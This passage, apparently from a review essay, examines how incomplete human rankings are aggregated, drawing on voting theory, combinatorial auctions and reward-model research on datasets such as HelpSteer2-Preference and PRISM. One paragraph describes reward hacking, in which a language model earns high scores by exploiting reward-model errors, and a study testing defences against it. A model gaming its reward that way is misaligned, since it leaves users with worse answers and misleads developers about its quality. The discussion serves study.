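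Step 2 is a much stronger assumption for groups than for individuals. It requires *independence*, which means that whether a group ranks W above X depends only on how its members rank W and X. Suppose a rule for ranking three or more options always turns individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking and respects unanimous preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such a rule can satisfy independence only by copying the ranking of one fixed person. Under any other such rule, the position of a third option can sometimes affect how the group ranks two others. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) generalises Arrow's theorem.

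Researchers can avoid this problem with impossible bundles by deleting them from everyone's ranking before counting, but they can't delete W, because it is possible and may be the best answer.

### Why it can work on ballots

In some elections, a voter who faces a long list of candidates may rank only a few, and the count routinely treats the others as worse. Terzopoulou and Endriss study these *top-truncated* rankings in *The Borda Class*. They consider it safe to assume that a voter with too many options will save effort by leaving out the ones she likes least.

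Ranking unlisted candidates last is reasonable in an election because voters see the whole list and decide where to stop, so leaving a candidate out is a kind of judgment. In a preference study, the researcher usually decides which combinations each rater sees, often at random, so a combination's absence is not evidence of what the rater thinks of it.

Even on ballots, the inference isn't certain. Terzopoulou and Endriss suggest that voters may rank candidates from parties they like and have paid more attention to. A voter might leave out a candidate from a small party because she has never heard of him, even if she would have liked him.

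Putting unranked candidates last also leaves open how many points they should get. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with four candidates and three voters. The first ranks a above b and stops, the second lists only b, and the third ranks c, d, a and b in that order. First place is worth 3 points.

| Points for an unranked candidate | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of last place | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | b |
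| Those of the highest free place | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | a and c tie |
| The average of the free places | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | a and b tie |

All three methods place unranked candidates below ranked ones, but they can produce different winners. In the example with W, X and Y, X wins under all three, with 8 points to the others' 4 and 3, because each rater leaves out only one answer, which must take last place.

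Other ballots let people compare some options without ranking the rest below them. *Voting with Partial Orders* (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024) describes a user who prefers Instagram to Facebook and Facebook to TikTok, and prefers Gmail to Yahoo, but can't compare Uber with anything. Uber therefore neither beats nor loses to any other app. A rule that gives a point to every unbeaten app would give one to Uber, Instagram and Gmail. A rule that takes a point from every app that beats nothing would take one from Uber, TikTok and Yahoo. The user's judgments give no reason to favor either treatment of Uber over the other.

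### Unlisted packages in auctions

A second real case is the *combinatorial auction*, in which people bid on packages of goods, such as several radio licences, because some goods are worth more together. In a common format, the *XOR bid*, a bidder lists packages with a price for each and can win at most one of the listed packages. The auctioneer needs a rule for packages that aren't on the list.

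*The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (Bosshard and Seuken, 2020) uses a standard rule that values an unlisted package at the bidder's highest bid on any part of it, or at zero if she bid on no part. If she bids €5 million for licence A and €12 million for A, B and C together, the auctioneer values A and B together at €5 million and B alone at zero. The rule relies on *free disposal*, the assumption that extra goods never make anyone worse off because they can be thrown away. Without free disposal, every unlisted package is valued at zero, as in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018).

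These rules are safer than bottom placement is for AI answers. A bidder can always leave with nothing, which is worth zero to her, and in Bosshard and Seuken's model no bidder receives a package on which her bid is zero. She may miss a good deal, but she can't end up with a terrible package that she left off her list. She also chooses which packages to list and bears most of the harm from a bad list herself. A person who asks an AI model for help has no say in which answers the raters saw, and a refusal isn't a harmless default if she attempts the repair anyway.

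The version with free disposal also avoids the most obvious errors of ranking unlisted combinations last, because a package never counts as worth less than one of its parts. Researchers could apply this idea by ranking an unseen answer at least as high as the highest-ranked answer it dominates. This would work for tone and correctness but not always for detail, because a user can't easily discard instructions that have already misled her.

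Even in auctions, bidders don't usually consider the packages they leave unlisted worthless. Twenty goods form more than a million packages, and Hudson and Sandholm (2002) point out in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* that bidders won't bid on all of them and may miss packages they would have won. They argue that every package in a spectrum auction has some value to every bidder, who could at least rent out or resell the licences. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom predicted in *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding* that people would make only a few significant bids, and their experiments supported this.

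European electricity auctions show that the harm from ranking unlisted combinations last depends on which ones people leave out. Hübner and Hug (2025), in *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions*, study sellers and buyers who bid on whole profiles of power over the day. The day-ahead auction allows at most 24 profiles in each exclusive group, so participants can lose profit, and society can lose welfare, when a good profile isn't on the list. Hübner and Hug call this the *missing bids problem*. They also give technically infeasible profiles a value of minus infinity, but this does no harm because they use the values only to pick profiles. It wouldn't work in a least-squares fit, which needs finite values.

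Missing bids matter less when a bidder can predict prices well. If she considers 20 price scenarios, she can list the best profile for each and still have four bids left. Her loss then depends on how far the real prices are from those in her scenarios. This result assumes that no bidder can influence prices and that the auction accepts each bidder's most profitable bid. The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer can safely leave many bundles unranked if she knows which ones a model will have to choose between, but training may make that hard to predict.

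### Leaving the gaps in place

The simplest alternative is to leave unseen bundles unranked. In *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, Lu and Boutilier (2020) show that a group can still choose an option by considering every complete ranking compatible with each person's judgments and picking the option with the lowest maximum regret.

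In the example with W, X and Y, each rater's missing answer could go first, second or third. W could score at most 5 Borda points less than the best answer, X at most 7, and Y at most 10. The method therefore picks W, unlike bottom placement. W's largest possible shortfall is against Y, so the researcher should next ask the raters to compare those two. In Lu and Boutilier's experiments, the method found good and often optimal choices from a relatively small part of people's preferences.

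Auctioneers can do something similar with prices. Hudson and Sandholm's program keeps lower and upper limits on the value of every package and asks bidders for more information only when necessary. For the bidder above, it would record a range of €5 million to €12 million for A and B together, whereas the XOR rule records only the lower limit. In simulated auctions, the share of all possible information that the program needed fell towards zero as the number of goods increased.

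Gaps can also reflect disagreement between people. *Selective Preference Aggregation* proposes sorting options into tiers and comparing only options from different tiers. If people disagree about which of two options is better, both go into the same tier, which may be near the top.

Sometimes a program needs a complete ranking anyway. Nishimura and Ok ask how best to approximate an incomplete preference with a complete one. A simple approach is to average all the compatible rankings, which puts B in the middle in the earlier example with A+, A and B. Bottom placement instead uses only the compatible ranking that puts B lowest.

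### Treating feasibility as a constraint

Excluding impossible bundles with constraints is cleaner than placing them anywhere in the ranking. In the work that includes the car-rental problem, Boutilier and colleagues use a utility function that gives every bundle a value, whether or not it can occur, and a separate set of constraints that define which bundles are feasible. The program then looks for the feasible bundle with the highest value.

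In the socket example, let *r* be 1 if an answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be 1 if it gives full instructions and 0 otherwise. The constraint

*r* + *f* ≤ 1

excludes all nine impossible bundles. In the small example with two features, the researcher fits the additive model to the three possible bundles and gets the correct effects of 2 and 1. The model predicts a value of 3 for full instructions with a refusal, more than for any other bundle. Without the constraint, a program would recommend something that can't exist. With it, the program recommends full instructions, worth 2.

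The constraint serves the same purpose as ranking unlisted combinations last, but doesn't affect the estimates. If the definition of "refusal" becomes looser, the developer can remove the constraint by deleting one line and keep all the values. She should still ask raters about the answers that the new definition makes possible, because the predicted 3 assumes that refusals and full instructions don't interact.

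Boutilier and colleagues also note that preferences about infeasible outcomes are not directly relevant to a decision, so there is no need to ask about them. This agrees with the first three steps of the argument for bottom placement but makes the fourth unnecessary, because a program that excludes impossible bundles doesn't need to rank them. But a constraint can't replace missing judgments about possible bundles. Excluding every unseen answer as if it were infeasible would have nearly the same effect as putting it last.

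### A value in the middle

In *Toy model piece 1: Partial preferences revisited*, Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could learn human values, proposed giving unmentioned states of the world a middle value. He argues that if someone ranks ten states, we shouldn't conclude that all ten are better, or all worse, than the states they didn't mention.

In the simplest case, a person's judgments form separate *chains*, each a complete ranking of some bundles, with no comparisons between chains. If a chain has *n* + 1 bundles, the bundle in position *k*, counting from 0 at the bottom, gets the value

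U = 2*k* − *n*.

The bundles in a chain of four get the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and those in a chain of three get −2, 0 and 2. A bundle that she hasn't compared with anything is a chain of one and gets 0. An unseen harmless answer therefore ranks above a catastrophe at the bottom of a chain of four. Armstrong's method also handles judgments that form a cycle, by giving all the bundles in the cycle the same value.

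The formula gives sensible results for the five raters above. The two who prefer W to X contribute 1 each for W, −1 each for X and 0 for Y. The other three contribute 1 each for X, −1 each for Y and 0 for W. The totals are 2 for W, 1 for X and −3 for Y, the same as when we counted only real judgments.

A commenter objected to every chain having an average of 0. Suppose someone says that more social connection is better when everyone's basic needs are met, and that a good safety net is better for people in extreme poverty. The worlds where needs are met form one chain and the worlds with extreme poverty form another, so both groups get the same average value. Armstrong replied that the person should add a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met. That would solve the problem only if someone notices that the comparison is missing.

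Another commenter showed that the values depend on how finely people divide the options. If one chain runs from A up to D through B and C, and another runs from X up to Z through Y, then D has a value of 3 and Z has a value of 2, so D ranks higher. Suppose the second chain also includes two copies of X that differ from it by the position of a single atom, each very slightly worse than the last. That chain now has five members and Z has a value of 4, so Z ranks above D, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Armstrong suggested treating the tiny differences as a separate preference with a low weight, which would keep D ahead. For AI answers, adding nearly identical refusals to a study could similarly raise the score of the best refusal.

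Armstrong later marked this version as obsolete. In *Toy model piece #4*, he defines differences in value only within a chain, and says that extending them across chains doesn't work when combining several partial preferences. His revised approach is therefore closer to leaving some combinations uncompared.

A middle value is probably a better guess than the bottom for an ordinary unseen answer, but it is less cautious. A dangerous unseen answer would also get the middle value, 0, and rank above half of the answers in a typical chain. If a mistake could kill someone, the developer may reasonably want the model to avoid unfamiliar kinds of answers. She should state this as her own safety rule, since the raters never said those answers were bad.

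### Modelling what people considered

When people make their own lists, an option may be missing because they disliked it or because they never thought of it. Economists use the term *consideration set* for the options a person thinks about. *When the Universe Is Too Big* (Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues, 2025) models each person as first drawing a random consideration set, then ranking the options in it, with better options more likely to come first.

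The two stages are hard to tell apart. If 20% of people list a film among their favourites, perhaps everyone considered it and a fifth liked it enough to list it, or perhaps only a fifth considered it and all of them loved it. Ranking unlisted options last assumes the first explanation. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues show that researchers can't work out the exact probability that people considered an option from rankings of their top choices, even if they know how much people like each option. The rankings do limit how these probabilities compare between options. If researchers also make an assumption about how many options people consider on average, they can calculate upper and lower limits for each probability.

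The researchers tested this on a psychology experiment with two ranking tasks. In one, everyone considered the same known set of options, so the rankings showed how much people liked each option. The researchers then used those preferences to estimate which options people had considered in the other task.

A study of AI answers can avoid most of this guesswork by recording which answers each rater saw. An answer she never saw should stay unranked. If she saw twenty answers and ranked only her favourite five, she probably considers the other fifteen worse, like a voter who leaves candidates off a ballot, unless she stopped reading halfway through. A button for "I read this and would rank it lower" would distinguish the answers she considered worse from those she didn't read.

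## Human ratings of AI answers with several qualities

AI developers collect human judgments in two main ways. A rater can score an answer on each quality separately, or she can choose the better of two answers overall. Separate scores show how well she thinks the answer does on each quality, but not how much each quality matters to her. Her overall choice depends on how much each one matters, but it doesn't show which quality decided it. With either method, people judge only a tiny share of the answers a model could write, and a reward model has to predict scores for the rest.

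### Scores and choices for the same answers

Most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, which makes it difficult to compare the two methods fairly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same pairs of answers to about 10,000 requests. Raters first scored each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained their choice in writing. They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

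Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments and rounded their average. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three judgments were too far apart, and then 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs.

The raters' choices closely followed the differences in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. But in about 27% of pairs the two answers had the same helpfulness score, and in 45.5% of those the raters still consistently preferred one answer. Two answers can deserve the same score even though one is a little better, because each point on the scale covers a range of quality. The answers may also differ in another attribute, such as correctness.

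The 45.5% figure probably overstates how often equal scores hid a real preference. Suppose three raters find two answers equally good and each picks one at random as "slightly better". All three will pick the same answer a quarter of the time, and the dataset will show a consistent preference. With five raters, the dataset will always show one, because at least three must pick the same answer and the researchers keep the three most similar judgments. The instructions also told raters to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers, which turns ties into a preference for brevity.

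The 22% of pairs with an average of zero probably include many that raters found equally good or incomparable. Dropping them keeps unreliable judgments out of the training data, but the reward model will still score and rank answers like these, using what it learned from other pairs.

### Turning several scores into one

Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer, so developers who collect attribute scores usually add them up with weights:

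score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

In the earlier example, the guide without a warning wins if safety has a low weight, and the refusal wins if safety has a high weight. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which answer the model learns to give. A weighted sum is also additive, so it can't represent that full instructions are good with a warning and bad without one.

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of choosing the weights for the attributes. Some developers weight all attributes equally or use a random selection of them. Others search for the weights that do best on a benchmark, which risks tuning the model to that benchmark. Others train another network to set the weights, which makes the weights harder to inspect.

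Their own method gives less weight to attributes with widely spread scores. It measures spread by the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers that receive each possible score. An attribute's weight is proportional to e^(−H/2). If 90% of answers score 1 on one safety rule and the rest score 0, the rule's entropy is 0.33. If scores on another rule are spread evenly over five values, its entropy is 1.61. With only these two rules, the first would get a weight of 0.66 and the second 0.34.

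Li and colleagues chose this method because, among ten safety rules, those with higher entropy predicted less accurately which answer people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.84 to −0.96, depending on the dataset. They suggest that evenly spread scores are often little better than guesses. However, a language model produced the scores, so high entropy may only mean that the model had trouble applying the rule. The formula also gives the highest weight to a rule that scores every answer the same, because its entropy is zero, even though such a rule doesn't distinguish between any answers. Most importantly, the weights depend on how the scores are distributed, not on how much anyone cares about privacy or discrimination.

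### Training on both kinds of data

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on their scores, their choices, or both, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Training data | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Scores for all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0% |
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5% |
| Choices, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% |
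| Helpfulness scores first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7% |

The best model trained on scores and the best one trained on choices differed by only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in it, including how strong each preference is. Using both kinds of data added another 0.7 points, a small gain on a single test, but one that fits their view that scores and choices contain somewhat different information.

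Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on overall choices and attribute scores together. One output learns from the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the other learns to predict the scores. Both outputs use the same internal representation of the answer, so what the network learns from one kind of data can improve the output trained on the other.

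The joint reward model was meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. In one test, a language model wrote up to 405 answers to each request, the reward model picked the best, and a larger reward model scored the picks. The requests came from a different dataset than the training data. As the number of answers grew, the larger model's scores fell for one leading method's picks and rose for the joint model's. Training two separate reward models and averaging their scores worked less well, because the one trained on the scarcer attribute data was weak and made the average less accurate. No people rated the picks, so the result depends on how well the larger model's scores match human judgments.

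Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if overall choices and attribute scores tend to favour the same answers, a high overall score guarantees a minimum for the average of the attribute scores, but not for each score. An answer that is right, complete and warm can have a high average even if it never mentions the power supply. A developer who wants to rule out such answers needs a separate minimum for caution.

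### Leaving the trade-off to the rater

When raters make an overall choice, nobody has to set weights for the attributes, but each rater has to weigh them herself. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the freedom to do so *discretion* and illustrate it with a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another gently recommends a doctor who will surely help, and a third tells the user they are healthy and suggests more sleep. Accuracy, referring people to experts and reducing anxiety are all desirable. A rater who cares most about reducing anxiety might pick the third answer, and one who cares most about expert help might pick either of the others, but the dataset records only which answer won.

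Buyl and colleagues measured how often such conflicts occur in two collections of human choices about safety, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured an answer or all that did favoured the same one.

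When the principles agreed on which answer was better, people still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but the raters did not work from these 21 principles and may have cared about something that isn't among them. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some of the answers. Its own overall choices went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but that is a poor benchmark because it compares GPT-4o's choices with its own judgments.

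How often people side with a principle when it conflicts with others gives an estimate of its priority. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked near the top and being helpful near the bottom, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm. Reward models trained on these choices mostly learned the same priorities, putting 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles in a different order. But two language models trained with those reward models disagreed with the human order on 44% and 71% of pairs, slightly more than before the training. A random order would disagree on about half. The researchers measured this by asking the language models to compare answers, so the models might follow the human priorities more closely when they write answers themselves.

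Detailed instructions can reduce raters' discretion. HelpSteer2-Preference told its raters to put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A rater who applies this order to the socket example would usually place a refusal below an accurate guide, because the refusal doesn't do what the user asked. Safety isn't on the list because the dataset's creators had removed unsafe content. Raters would then choose consistently, but their choices would reflect the priorities of whoever wrote the instructions.

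### What people say matters and what they reward

A developer could instead ask people how much each attribute matters and use their responses as weights. This works only if people's stated priorities match how they rate real AI answers.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this on PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven attributes from 0 to 100. Helpfulness had the highest average, at 90, safety averaged 81, and reflecting the participant's own values had the lowest, at 54. Participants then held about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the first message of each conversation, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared answers to the same message, so differences between people and topics could not distort the results.

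| Feature of the answer | Change in rating when the feature increases by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Similarity to the request | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length had the largest effect, though the survey had no question about it. Phrases expressing caution had no measurable effect, even though participants had said safety was important.

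On average, participants who gave an attribute a higher priority didn't clearly reward the matching feature more. The researchers used the number of cautious phrases as a stand-in for safety, for example, and the density of numbers and names for factual content. A priority one standard deviation higher raised the effect of the matching feature by only 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08.

But these stand-ins were poor. Cautious phrases had almost no connection with how safe people found an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore tried measuring how strong *other* participants considered the language model that wrote the answer. On this measure, people did reward the attributes they had called important. When the researchers included both measures in one analysis, the effect was 0.85 points and the stand-ins had no effect. A smaller effect remained after the researchers removed overall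 quality, so the result isn't only due to some models being better in general. People's stated priorities do seem meaningful, but they refer to qualities that a reader perceives, which are hard to detect by counting words.

Specific requests were more informative about length, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Even so, personal information hardly helped to predict which answers people would prefer. A model fitted to everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. None of the four ways of adding stated priorities improved on that, and the most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better general model added 1.11. Chen and colleagues found signs of stable differences between people, but six conversations are too few to measure one person's weights accurately. The answers were short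 and came from older models, so length may well have a different effect today.

Another reason for a mismatch is that people may have trouble putting their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. They then tested how well the model predicted 13 new choices by each participant.

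| What the model knew | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from those choices | 73% |

Earlier choices predicted slightly better than instructions, by less than half a question out of 13. Two well-chosen earlier choices matched the instructions. The AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices, so text can evidently convey the information, but people leave some of it out. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56% picked that method, which is not clearly better than chance.

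Ellis and Huang's experiment was about money and probabilities, so its percentages may not apply to AI answers. The problem could be worse for these answers, which have more attributes to describe. This problem is a reason to be cautious about letting a language model answer comparison questions for someone based on one written description.

### Preferences that differ between datasets

Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, examined what raters rewarded in seven widely used datasets. They trained a small network to describe the difference between two answers with about four features out of a possible 32, without deciding in advance which attributes to look for. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimated how much the feature changed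 an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length was held constant.

Preferences about refusals varied sharply between datasets. On LMArena, where members of the public vote on answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. In a comparison of the same features across five of the datasets, flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and an informal tone helped on LMArena but hurt in PRISM.

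These conflicts don't necessarily mean that people disagree, because the datasets contain different requests. Someone may enjoy a joke about hot dogs and dislike one about chest pain. The value of tone then depends on the request, and a reward model could learn this from enough examples of both. But if people really disagree about refusals, the weight that a reward model trained on the combined data gives each quality will depend on how many pairs came from each source, which probably nobody intended.

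Movva and colleagues showed that a developer can correct an unwanted preference directly. They trained a reward model on the LMArena votes, and it answered 8.9% of safety questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. After they reversed up to 1,000 votes that favored an unsafe answer over a refusal, its accuracy rose to 46.2% and its other abilities didn't suffer. This correction replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's, which seems justified for requests that could get someone hurt, as long as the developer discloses it.

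### Answers that nobody compared

Datasets also differ in which preferences they can measure, which Movva and colleagues distinguish from the preferences that raters express. If both answers in every pair include a warning, or neither does, the comparisons cannot show how much warnings matter, however many people rate them. The reward model will still score answers with and without warnings, based on whatever else in the data resembles them.

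Those resemblances can mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because most of the raters were politically left of centre or in the centre. A reward model might still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

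When people's preferences are strong, a single vote can also greatly change the prediction for a new pair. Suppose 99 of 100 raters prefer answer A to a dangerous guide, 99 of 100 prefer answer C to the same guide, and nobody has compared A with C. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A and C equal scores and predicts an even split. If one more rater had preferred the guide to A, the odds in A's favour would have been 98 to 2 instead of 99 to 1, about half as high, and the formula would predict that only 33% of raters prefer A to C. If 60 of 100 raters had preferred each answer to the guide, the same one-vote change would have moved the prediction only from 50% to 49%.

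One careless click can therefore greatly affect the scores of two answers, A and C, when both scores come from comparisons with a terrible answer. Real reward models learn from many pairs at once, which reduces the effect of any one click, but comparing A with C directly is the surest remedy.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

A reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater, even when no rater clicks carelessly. In an example adapted from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), five raters judge answers that differ in detail and in the number of safety checks. Four raters value an answer by the sum of its detail and its number of checks. The fifth wants as little detail as possible and doesn't care about checks.

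| Answer | Detail | Checks | Value to each of the four | Value to the fifth | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2.91 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.94 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.97 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The raters compare only a, b and c, and in every pair four of the five prefer the more detailed answer. A developer uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a *linear* reward model, which gives each attribute a fixed weight per unit. Since a beats b by the same majority as b beats c, the best fit puts b's score halfway between those of a and c. Going from a to b removes one unit of detail, while going from b to c removes one unit of detail and one safety check. The two drops in score can be equal only if a check adds nothing to the score, so the model gives detail a weight of 0.97 and checks a weight of 0.

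Answer d then gets the lowest score. The model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer c to d, but all five prefer d. The four raters know that the step from b to c is twice as bad for them as the step from a to b, but their choices show only which answer they prefer, not by how much.

In this example, asking the raters to compare c with d would correct the error. But Ge and colleagues prove that more questions aren't always enough. Even if every rater ranks all the answers and each rater's own preferences fit a linear model, the linear model that best fits the combined rankings can reverse a unanimous preference. This holds for the Bradley-Terry formula and for a broad class of other ways to measure fit. Their proof places a near-copy next to each answer. Everyone prefers one near-copy to its original, but the two are so similar that ranking them wrongly hardly worsens the fit. The disputed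 pairs are much further apart, so they determine the weights.

A model with a separate score for each answer wouldn't have this problem, because changing one answer's score wouldn't change any other's. But it couldn't score an answer that nobody had judged. A reward model has to generalize from some answers to others, and what it learns from other answers can outweigh people's judgments about a particular pair.

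Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It fills the places from the top, each time choosing the answer that beats the most others by majority vote among those that a permitted ranking could put next. The rule needs the majority result for each pair, or a good estimate of it, so it suits a list of 81 bundles better than the unlimited range of possible texts.

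Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the problem can persist with more flexible models. Polynomials of any fixed degree can still fail to respect unanimous preferences, and so can neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. Three raters are enough for the polynomial result. The number of answers in the proof grows with the degree, from four for a linear model to 112 for a polynomial of degree ten.

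Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on how large the model's weights can be. When raters disagree about a pair, a large difference in scores is penalised whichever answer it favours, and this keeps the weights small. The model then uses its limited weight to fit the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences. In the table, every compared pair differed in detail and none differed only in safety checks, so detail got all the weight.

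This explanation suggests that choosing different pairs to compare could help. If the differences between compared answers are all equally large and point equally often in every direction, then under some further assumptions a linear model respects all unanimous preferences, even for pairs that nobody has compared. The model can still violate majority preferences. Real data will never be this even, because some attributes nearly always occur together, but a developer could add pairs that differ in rarely varied attributes or give such pairs more weight.

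The proofs don't show how often reward models contradict a unanimous preference in practice. Each proof constructs a special set of answers on which a model of a given size fails, and the answers in the reversed pair are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly would do little harm. Modern reward models are also far larger than the networks in the theorem. The practical risk probably lies in cases like answer d, where people never judged that kind of answer and the model has learned to give no weight to what makes it good. Hollender and Kraiczy add that unanimity is rare among many raters but common among a few written principles. Developers who judge answers by written principles could therefore check directly whether the reward model ever ranks an answer above one that is better on every principle.

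### Buttons for "can't compare" and "can't occur"

Such checks don't help if the judgments themselves are forced. HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't let raters mark two answers as incomparable or tied. Buyl and colleagues note that datasets of human preferences rarely let people express indifference, because such a response seems uninformative. But if raters could mark the guide without a warning and the refusal as incomparable, the developer would learn that any order between the two comes from the reward model or the developer's own rules.

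HelpSteer2-Preference let raters choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Raters could also skip pairs they couldn't judge well. The researchers removed the "neither" ratings before training, which is reasonable for a model that learns from comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry formula cannot record that both answers are terrible. That is a good reason to collect attribute scores as well, since they do record it.

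PRISM let participants answer "not applicable" when they rated the attributes of the answer they liked best. In conversations where they chose the topic, they selected this option 21% of the time when asked whether the answer reflected their values, and 19% of the time when asked whether it covered several viewpoints. A person asking for a pancake recipe, for example, doesn't need several viewpoints. Without this option, participants would have given a number anyway, and a developer might have read a low rating as a fault in the answer.

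It is hard to predict how an "incomparable" button for raters of AI answers would affect the reward model trained on their judgments. The closest evidence comes from the economic experiments in which people contradicted themselves less when they could decline to choose, but those concerned gambles and headsets. A direct test would give the button to a random half of the raters, train one reward model on each half's judgments, and check both models against new choices by people who had enough time and information. It should also count how often each model scores one answer much higher than another when raters called the two incomparable.

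A "can't occur" button matters less when raters read real texts, because every answer they see is a combination that has occurred. It would be useful in surveys that describe answers by their attributes, where a designer can accidentally combine a refusal with full instructions. A reward model also scores only texts that some model has written, so it never has to score the impossible combinations for which ranking last is suitable.
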